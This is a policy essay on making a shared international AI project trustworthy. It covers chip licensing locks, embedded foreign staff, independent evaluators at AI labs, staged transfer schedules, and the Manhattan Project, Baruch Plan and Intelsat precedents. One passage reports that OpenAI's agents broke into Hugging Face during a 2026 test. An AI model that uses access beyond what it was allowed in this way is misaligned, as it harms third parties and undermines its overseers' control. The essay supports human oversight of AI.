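In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could use them too.

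China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may not show what its officials believed. But a flexHEG chip with expiring licences would contain a way for outsiders to stop it, which Nvidia said its own chips did not have. The chip's supporters would have to persuade buyers that nobody could use this mechanism except under the agreed rules.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the design and having experts from rival countries question every choice in it. They note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so publishing a standard might not be enough to reassure people. Countries that were still suspicious could develop a new design together.

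If the blocs could not cooperate even on that, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip. All data would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. One bloc's back door would not work unless the other's processor had it too. The blocs could also nest two enclosures, each made by a different side. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. It would also make sabotage easier, because one faulty processor could stop the chip.

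Inspectors would also have to watch production, since a factory might not follow the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest having representatives of each major bloc on site, sending chips to randomly chosen testing centres, and examining about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. That sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 1% chance if there were ten. Sampling would therefore work better against a government that needed many compromised chips for a large secret project than against one that needed only a few to steal a model's weights.

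### What exists so far

Some of the components are already on sale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, points out that chips such as Nvidia's H100 have security features that could support AI governance, but that few projects use them. These features, known as confidential computing, protect data while a chip processes it and can provide evidence of which software is running. The institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated how a company might lease a valuable AI model to a customer it didn't trust.

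When the flexHEG papers came out in 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne thought new firmware might make existing chips require regular authorisation, but only with the manufacturer's help. Skilled attackers can sometimes get past a chip's firmware checks by disturbing its voltage at the right moment. Cryptographic proofs, which need no special hardware, are still "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to the think tank IFP.

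Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four security processors with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken into any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. AI chips give off far more heat, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but the full system of international signatures, enforced rules and jointly supervised factories existed only as a proposal.

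The papers estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that a simpler enclosure that shows signs of tampering could be ready in one to three years. Building the system into the chips would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. That allows one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. If manufacturers started in October 2026, unlocked chips would remain useful for frontier AI until between mid-2030 and late 2034. The papers aimed for deployment by 2027, so they recommend starting with parts that data centres can add to existing chips.

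Petrie and colleagues hoped that export controls would create demand for the technology. In January 2025 the US government announced rules requiring strict security for some foreign data centres, but it abandoned them that May. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill could get some of the same engineering done, but it would give foreign governments no say over chips in the United States. It would also give buyers abroad more reason to distrust American chips.

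Even a finished system would not cover the chips already in data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, followed by recalls to fit some of them with locks. A state with its own factories could also go back to making unlocked chips, though its partners would have time to react. No country currently makes frontier chips on its own, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could slow such a state by withholding equipment and parts. Their leverage would depend on the supply chain staying spread across several countries.

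## Foreign staff and facilities on partners' soil

Hosting partners' engineers and placing data centres in partner countries require no new technology, unlike locking chips, and a new head of government would struggle to undo either. The government could cancel the engineers' passes and send them home, but they would still know how the system works. A data centre in Japan would remain under the protection of Japanese police regardless of what Washington ordered.

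Foreign staff also make the other devices work better. Partners could be surer that the project carried out the results of votes if their own citizens worked at the machines. Inspectors comparing a deposited weights file with the real one need somebody who knows which servers the project actually uses.

### Observers, operators and researchers

The value of embedded staff depends on the job they do. Observers read internal reports, attend meetings and raise an alarm if the project hides a model or copies the weights. If they are expelled, they can tell their governments how far the project had got, and the expulsion is itself a warning. But observers don't enable partners to run or stop the system, so a warning is useful mainly to partners with other leverage, such as a chip licence they can refuse to renew.

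Observers also need enough time to review the evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

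Operators keep the data centres and training runs going. Suppose partner citizens hold a third of these posts and the leading state needs eight months to train replacements. Expelling the partner citizens would disrupt the project for up to eight months, which gives the partners time to respond. If the leading state quietly trained replacements for six months first, the disruption would last only two. Operators therefore give the partners a temporary power to halt the project, and the treaty would have to prevent the leading state from training replacements in advance.

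AI may eventually do the operators' work. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Once it can, a leading state will find foreign operators much easier to replace.

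Partners' researchers learn enough to rebuild the system at home. This leaves the partners with the power to use such a system, but only after they have found chips and data and spent months on training. The researchers' knowledge also goes out of date. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so a partner that took 18 months to rebuild what its researchers had seen would have a model well behind the leading state's latest.

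A government can lock out all three kinds of staff overnight, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed by covering the company's own foreign employees. The three kinds differ in what they have learned by the time they lose access.

### The British Mission at Los Alamos

Britain merged much of its atomic work into the American project under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and about two dozen scientists from Britain went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Several were refugees from continental Europe. The scientists joined American groups across the laboratory instead of forming their own unit, and led a few of those groups.

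Rudolf Peierls ran a theoretical group that studied implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. Otto Frisch's group measured how much enriched uranium a chain reaction needs. James Tuck worked on the explosive lenses that shaped the implosion. William Penney calculated the effects of the blast and watched the Nagasaki attack from an accompanying plane. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, encouraged scientists to discuss problems across groups, so the visitors learned much more than their own tasks required.

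They kept that knowledge when a 1946 American law ended the cooperation. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, and Penney led the design work. His team modified the Nagasaki design, and Britain exploded the result off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

Historians generally give the mission much credit for the design. Ferenc Szasz, who wrote a book about its members, treats their years at Los Alamos as a foundation of the British bomb. Margaret Gowing's official history of the British programme shows how much Britain still had to do for itself. The Americans had kept the British out of Hanford, which produced the plutonium, so Britain had to design and build its own reactors and chemical plant. That work largely set the timetable. The mission probably saved years of trial and error, though nobody can say how many. Almost six years still passed between the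 decision and the test.

After an expulsion, the partners in an AI project could be in a similar position, knowing how to build a model but lacking the chips to train it. They might also lose some of the people who have that knowledge. Tuck went back to work at Los Alamos within a few years, and Frisch left the British atomic programme for Cambridge in 1947.

### Half the chips abroad

Data centres on partners' soil would supply the equipment that Britain lacked. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which advisers including Oppenheimer wrote for the US State Department, proposed an early version of the idea. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory, because the other countries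 would still have theirs and the seizure would warn them. The United States took a modified version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and nobody tested the arrangement.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would similarly place half of the project's chips in partner countries and half in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and easier to expand. The draft treaty puts the partners' half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so one ally could legally host all of it. Partners would be safer with several sites, because the leading state would then have to pressure several governments. But smaller sites are worse for training large models.

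Suppose, using invented figures, that the project has 10 million identical chips: 5 million in the United States, 2 million each in Britain and Japan, and 1 million in Germany. The United States seizes the half on its soil, expels the foreign staff and turns out to have kept a copy of the weights.

| The day after | United States | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Project chips | 5 million, under one government | 5 million, under three governments |
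| Time for a training run that needs 500 million chip-days | 100 days | 250 days at the largest site |
| Weights | A full copy | Copies already on their servers, or that they can decrypt |
| Experienced training researchers | 850 | 150 |

The partners could shorten the run by linking their sites. If the slower connections between sites wasted a fifth of the computing, the run would take 125 days. The partners would still have fewer people to improve the methods. If American researchers tripled training efficiency every year and the partners' researchers multiplied it by only 1.5, the United States would get four times as much from the same number of chips after two years. If Washington also took over another 10 million chips from American companies, it would have three times as many chips as the partners and twelve times the effective computing.

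Even so, the split would help the partners considerably. The United States would lose half the project's chips on the day it broke the deal, a sizeable penalty, and the partners could run the existing model on as many project chips as the United States had left. Expiring licences would strengthen the partners' position. If every chip needed signatures from six of the nine founders, the eight partners could renew the licences at their own sites and let those at American sites lapse.

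The foreign sites would need engineers who could keep running them if Washington cut the connection. Under MacAskill's plan, the project contracts development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If those companies did all the training in America and used the foreign sites only to answer customers' requests, the partners would be left with chips but few people who knew how to train a model on them. They would do better to insist that some large training runs take place abroad, with mixed teams.

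### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

No government has foreign staff inside a frontier project on these terms. The nearest current practice is embedding independent evaluators, who don't represent foreign states. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, pledged that it would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

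Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that other evaluators get less access than METR. Those in the lowest of three tiers study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

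On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the others have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
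| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records | Selected models, evaluations and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

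Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

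thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described.

No law obliges either company to host evaluators. The Apollo and Transluce pilots will end on schedule, and Anthropic could presumably stop hosting METR as freely as it started. The evaluators' main protection is the right to complain in public. All three groups in the table can say if a company's redactions affected their work, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

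A related case suggests how useful this right is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a separate review that began before the embedding programme, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could see METR's conclusions and knew that they couldn't check them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap.

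A leading state would have the same worry about a partner's researchers, and with more reason, because the partners want those researchers to learn the roadmap. Anthropic has accepted observers while still withholding its model's architecture. Partners who want their staff to be more than observers would have to write that into the treaty and list what those staff may see.

### Spies, clearances and loyalty

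The British Mission is also the best argument against embedding foreigners. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of Peierls's group, gave the Soviet Union details of the implosion design. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949, three years before Britain tested its own bomb. Leslie Groves, the American general in charge of the project, had relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was safe. But an all-American laboratory would have leaked too, because two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

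Even without foreign staff, AI companies were poorly protected against insiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in 2024 that none met the security level at which a company could probably stop an insider, though companies may have improved since then. Organisations that send staff also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

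The usual remedy is to limit what each person sees. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from colleagues on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Limited access suits observers, who only need evidence of a breach, but it suits researchers badly, because someone who has seen a single component can't rebuild the system.

The leading state could use vetting to withdraw without expelling anyone. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff before they start, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. A leading state with the same right could reject every candidate until the posts were empty. The treaty could let the state refuse named individuals but require it to accept a replacement within, say, 30 days, and treat unfilled posts as a breach. Vetting should be easiest among the five English-speaking founders in MacAskill's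 plan, because they already share intelligence.

Embedded staff will also have divided loyalties. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A partner wants its citizens on the project to keep some loyalty to home, because otherwise they might not report a breach. The leading state can weaken that loyalty with high salaries and citizenship. The partner can also abuse their loyalty, since Forethought lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats other countries could make. If one country supplied most of the operators, it could halt the project by calling them home, so the partners should divide those posts among themselves.

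The leading state's employees may be afraid to talk to foreign staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi thinks the firings could discourage others from speaking to assessors. Partners could ask for a rule that protects anyone who answers an observer's questions, although employees would still depend on the leading state's courts to enforce it.

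## Transfer in stages, each conditioned on the last

Treaties, locked chips and foreign staff give each side more to lose by breaking a large deal. Staged transfer limits how much of the deal is at risk at any one time, because neither side takes a step until inspectors have confirmed the previous one.

In the invented game from the first section, an honoured deal gave the leading state 6 and its partners 6, a deal broken by the leading state gave them 9 and 0, and no deal gave them 4 and 3. Suppose the two sides divide the deal into ten equal parts. If the leading state cheats on the first part, it gets 0.9 instead of 0.6. The partners then stop, so it gets only 0.4 for each of the other nine parts, for a total of 4.5 instead of 6. The partners end up 0.3 worse off than if they had refused the deal, compared with 3 worse off if the leading state had broken the undivided deal. They can respond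 without a court or an army, because they only have to stop giving.

Transferring in stages also limits the damage if a government changes its mind. A new head of government can halt the schedule, but the partners keep whatever copies and know-how they already have, and they may not yet have closed their own projects. Each step has a due date, so if one is missed, the partners soon know that something is wrong. Both sides learn in the early stages whether inspections work, before much depends on them.

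### A sample schedule

No government has agreed to such a schedule for a frontier project. The nearest recent text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. One appendix sets out gradual stages from today's conditions to the full agreement. A schedule for sharing a project might look like this.

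| Stage | Leading state gives | Partners give | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | A list of its data centres, large training runs and best models | The same list for their own projects | The information, though it goes out of date |
| 2. Inspection | Access to the listed sites and records | The same access, and a promise not to enlarge their frontier projects | What the inspectors learned |
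| 3. Use through an interface | Guaranteed use of its best model | Money and priority deliveries of chip equipment | The money and equipment |
| 4. Joint operation | Posts for partners' engineers, and new data centres on partners' soil | Engineers, sites, electricity and a halt to their largest training runs | The engineers' know-how, and the partners' lost months of training |
| 5. Shared weights | Copies of its models, oldest first | Their own models and data, and the closure of rival projects | Every copy that a partner can decrypt |
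| 6. Shared votes | A binding say over what the project trains and releases | A permanent ban on frontier training elsewhere | Very little |

Voting rights come last because they are worth little until partners have the staff and chips to help carry out what is decided. Partners might still ask for an early vote on a few safety decisions.

The third stage is the most dangerous for the partners because they hand over equipment that the leading state can keep, in return for access that it can switch off overnight. They could reduce this risk by spreading deliveries over the life of the contract, so that shipments stop if access is cut. In the fifth stage, the danger shifts to the leading state, which can't recall weights that a partner has decrypted.

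A stage can move faster if both sides can withdraw what they have given. Each can then punish cheating by withdrawing its contribution, so patient partners can start with full cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied exchanges in which nobody can withdraw anything. Each side can then punish cheating only by refusing to give more, so an immediate move to full cooperation always fails because it leaves nothing to withhold. The leading state could therefore open its interface fully on the first day of stage three, as long as the partners' deliveries also continue month by month, but it would have to release its weights gradually because it cannot take them back.

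### How large a step can be

The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. At each stage, both sides simultaneously hand over something they can't take back. Each side values what it receives at *v* times what it gives up. A gain at the next stage is worth only *d* times as much as the same gain now, because it comes later and may never come. Each transfer is *q* times the size of the one before, and any cheating ends the exchange.

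A side that cheats on a step saves the cost of that step. A side that honours it pays that cost, but then gains *v* − 1 times the size of every later step. Honouring therefore pays if

(*v* − 1)(*dq* + *d*²*q*² + *d*³*q*³ + …) ≥ 1

which simplifies to *vdq* ≥ 1. The steps may shrink, but if they shrink too fast, too little lies ahead to keep either side honest. They also have to add up to the whole exchange, so the first step is 1 − *q* of the whole. Since *q* can't be smaller than 1/(*vd*), the first step can be at most

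1 − 1/(*vd*)

If each side values what it gets at twice what it gives (*v* = 2) and *d* is 0.9, the first step can be 44% of the whole, the second 25%, the third 14%, and so on.

Once the first stage has gone well, the partners are fairly safe. If the leading state cheats at the second stage, they have given 69% of their share and received 44% of the leading state's, which they value at 89, so they are still ahead. They lose only if the leading state cheats at the first stage, and they can reduce that loss by making the first step smaller. If each step were 0.8 times the last, for example, the first would be 20%.

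If there is a 40% chance before each new stage that the leading state stops needing its partners and ends the exchange, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.54, because the next stage has only a 60% chance of happening.

| Chance per stage that the leading state stops needing partners | Largest first step | Handed over after three stages | Handed over after six stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 83% | 97% |
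| 20% | 31% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 50% | No schedule holds | – | – |

At 40%, the exchange probably won't last long enough for the last two columns to apply. On average, about a sixth of the whole would change hands before it ended. At 50%, *vd* is 0.9, so each step would have to be larger than the one before, and the steps would never add up to a fixed total.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the leading state leaves openly between stages. If it might instead accept the partners' step and give nothing in return, the partners would expect to receive less at every stage. With the same *v* and *d*, no schedule would hold if the chance of betrayal at each stage exceeded about 25%.

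The side that gains less from the exchange limits which schedules can hold. If the leading state valued the partners' contributions at only 1.1 times what it gave in return, no schedule would hold, even if there were no risk that it would stop needing the partners. Partners therefore have a strong interest in offering things the leading state can't easily get elsewhere, such as chip equipment.

Shorter stages let the two sides exchange much more early on. Suppose the 40% is a yearly risk, spread evenly over the year. With yearly stages, the first step is 7%. Half-yearly stages each carry a risk of about 23%, so the first step can be 32%, and six months later the two sides can have exchanged 54% of the whole. Lockwood and Thomas likewise find that the losses caused by gradualism disappear as the time between steps approaches zero. But shortening the stages wouldn't help if each transfer itself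 made the leading state less dependent on its partners.

The time inspectors need also limits how short a stage can be. If the next step falls due before they can report on the last, a party that cheats receives two steps without giving anything in return. With *v* at 2, *d* at 0.9 and no other risk, the largest first step then falls from 44% to 21%. With a 40% risk per stage, no schedule holds.

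The formula for the first step matches one that Lockwood and Thomas derive for players with linear costs and benefits. Their results are less encouraging when each further unit costs more to give than the last. In one of their examples, the players start at 40% of the ideal level of cooperation and approach 80% but never reach it. Close to the ideal level, another step by both sides brings almost no net benefit, but each player would still save a lot by skipping its own step.

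A frontier project probably resembles this example more than the straight line. The leading state would give up little by sharing a two-year-old model and a great deal by sharing its newest one. An agreement might therefore settle into a stable pattern where partners always receive models some months late. That would still be worth having, but partners who had closed their own projects because they expected equal access would have given up too much.

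The sample schedule also conflicts with the calculation because its steps get larger over time, while the calculated steps get smaller. A large fifth stage is safe only if what follows is valuable enough to keep both sides complying, and a few votes may not be. Releasing the oldest models first helps because it splits that stage into many smaller ones, with the next model still to come.

Each transfer can safely be larger than the last if the exchange makes the two sides more dependent on each other. Chisik (1998) models countries that lower their tariffs gradually. As their firms specialise and build factories to serve each other's markets, a trade war becomes more damaging, so the countries can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the start. A leading state that built its data centres around its partners' equipment might become more dependent on them in the same way. The state would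 become less dependent if its AI learned to design substitutes for that equipment.

### Why a known last stage is a problem

In the game with ten parts, both sides know that the tenth is the last. The leading state gets 0.9 by cheating on it and 0.6 by honouring it, and has no later part to lose, so it would cheat. The partners expect this and refuse the tenth part. The ninth then becomes the last part, so the leading state would cheat on that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier part, back to the first, which the partners also refuse. The earlier calculation, in which the leading state honours all ten parts, therefore holds only if nobody is sure when the exchange will end.

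The steps in the formula avoid this problem because they never end, so there is always a little left to give. A six-stage treaty has a last stage, so it does face the problem. Lockwood and Thomas point out that the same collapse occurs in joint projects with a fixed number of rounds, unless finishing the project brings an extra benefit.

The parties could create such a benefit with a deposit. Each side would place something worth a tenth of the whole exchange with a neutral holder, who would return it after the last transfer unless that side had cheated. With *v* at 2 and *d* at 0.9, a four-stage schedule of 40%, 32%, 18% and 10% then holds. A side that cheated in the last stage would save 10% of the exchange and forfeit a deposit of equal value. Cheating earlier would also lose it the remaining transfers. But the leading state must still want its deposit back at the end, and money may mean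 little to a state that can automate its economy.

The project can also avoid a final transfer by owing the partners a copy of each new model, if it finishes one every few months. This works as long as the partners also have something new to give, such as the next generation of chip equipment. Once they have handed over everything the leading state wants, that state is in the same position as at the tenth part of the game, even if the treaty runs for another thirty years.

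Partners who pay for a project together face a similar difficulty. In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects Without Commitment* (1991), two partners take turns contributing until the project is complete, and neither can recover what it has paid. The game has only one equilibrium, and in it some worthwhile projects remain unfinished. If the partners instead pledge contributions and pay only once the pledges cover the full cost, the outcome is efficient.

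Under this second method, both sides of a shared AI project would place their contributions with a trustee, who would release everything together once all of it had arrived. This works for money and encrypted weights, but not for engineers' know-how or the closure of a research programme. The method also needs pledges that nobody can withdraw, so it relies on the trustee to supply the commitment that the two sides lacked.

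If the parties take turns, they must decide who goes first. Lockwood and Thomas find that the order of moves matters little if the parties are very patient and the steps are small. Neither condition held when the United States offered to share control of atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan and the question of who moves first

American officials began planning a staged handover within months of Hiroshima. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime science office, proposed three stages. Countries would first share basic research through a United Nations agency. They would then accept inspections while gradually exchanging information about raw materials, plants and finally the most secret industrial methods. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

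A State Department version in December kept the stages but allowed a new one to begin before the previous one was complete. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on the stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. President Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. Overlapping stages would have avoided a deadlock over whether each one was complete, but each side would have risked losing more than one step.

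In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and told it to work in separate stages, so that success in each would build confidence for the next. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan on 14 June (speech reproduced in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The plan kept the Acheson–Lilienthal report's idea of an international atomic authority. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the countries had set punishments for violations. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

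The first step would have been a survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had "only two cards" to negotiate with, which were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have quit after the survey and kept both the information and all its bombs.

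Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. The United States would have given up its whole advantage before it knew whether the controls worked.

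Each government had asked the other to start by giving up what it most needed to keep. The order of steps in Baruch's plan also ran into the last-stage problem. By the time the United States had to destroy its bombs, it would already have had the uranium survey and the inspections, and the Soviet Union would have had little left to withhold. A leading state that asks its partners for a full list of their chips and laboratories before revealing its own would repeat this mistake, so in the sample schedule both sides share their lists at the same time.

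The two sides could in theory have traded smaller steps. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947, so it might have given up two or three at a time as surveyors worked through the Soviet mines. But those first bombs would have mattered far less than the last few, and the Soviets might still have thought the survey was worth more than the bombs. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, balancing the stages is hardest when the sides disagree about how powerful they are and what each stage is worth.

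The commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946 with ten votes in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the debate during the six months after Baruch's speech. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their atomic programmes throughout. By 1949 the United States had more than 100 bombs, and the Soviet Union had tested its first.

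Better sequencing probably wouldn't have saved the plan. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Soviet leaders saw wide access for foreign inspectors as a danger in itself. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The history is good evidence that a lopsided schedule gives a reluctant partner an easy reason to refuse, but much weaker evidence about whether a balanced one would have persuaded Stalin.

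*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that attributes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to a belief that it would cement the American advantage. Boudreaux, one of the researchers it covers, concludes that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the more hopeful precedent.

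The United States led in satellite technology and could have built the network alone, but in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why Washington wanted partners. The US government hoped to win a quick victory in the space race and gain influence in developing countries, which would have been harder with a system imposed by one country. It wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies.

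In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement on a global satellite communications system, which COMSAT managed. Votes depended on use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1%. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

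The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement obliged the members to negotiate permanent ones. As a first step, it required the interim committee to deliver its recommendations by 1 January 1969, according to a 1967 American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force 1973 |
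|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The American government had wanted to keep the ban on regional systems and had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The talks took more than two years. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, a participant recalled that Intelsat had some 69 members by then, and they wanted an international organisation instead of one the United States dominated. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and two-thirds of the members had signed it by December 1972.

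Washington accepted the loss for several reasons. Its negotiators had expected it since 1964, when they made promises about the permanent agreement in exchange for early control. That control had already given them what they most wanted. Intelsat had chosen the high-orbit satellites that suited poorer countries and the US military, and had reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Everyone had also expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. Even at 40%, the United States had a large say in a system that served its interests.

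This is a case of a leading state keeping a promise to share more later. But the 1964 agreement committed it only to negotiate, and the 40% cap came out of those talks. Partners also waited more than eight years for their larger share of the votes and about fifteen for COMSAT's role as manager to end. With AGI, as Forethought warns, American dominance might grow over time, and the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. In the step-size calculation, the chance that the United States would stop needing its partners was low and falling in the 1960s, but it might be high and rising in an AI project.

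A treaty for a shared AI project could improve on the 1964 agreement by fixing the later shares at the start. If MacAskill's draft cut the American share of 52% by two points every year until the members agreed on permanent terms, the share would fall to 40% after six years, so the United States would lose votes by stalling. Each cut would also be small enough that, in most years, breaking the treaty to avoid it would hardly be worth the trouble.

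## Graduated reciprocal steps without a prior agreement

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give something up first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side could get around this problem by making a small concession without negotiating it. He called the method GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

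A leading state could begin such a series without persuading a legislature or agreeing with its partners on what each stage is worth. The next head of government could end it just as easily, so GRIT does not bind a state as a treaty or a locked chip might. Osgood hoped it would change what each side believed about the other, which could make a binding agreement possible later.

### Osgood's rules

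Osgood was advising the United States on the nuclear arms race, but most of his rules carry over to other rivalries.

1. **Announce the steps.** The state explains publicly that it is starting a series of moves to reduce tension. It also announces each move in advance, so that the other side can't mistake it for an accident or a trick.
2. **Carry out each step on schedule.** The state does not wait for a reply. It keeps going for a while even if none comes, because a suspicious opponent may need to see several steps before it believes in the pattern.
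3. **Invite an answer without demanding one.** The other side chooses what to do in return, perhaps in a different field, so its government doesn't appear to be giving in.
4. **Make the step verifiable.** Outsiders should be able to see for themselves that the state has done what it announced.
5. **Keep the means of defence.** Osgood wanted the United States to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to resist an attack.
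6. **Enlarge the steps if the other side answers.** The state takes greater risks only as the other side takes some too.
7. **Respond in proportion if exploited.** The state resists the particular encroachment, goes no further than restoring the earlier position, and then resumes the series.

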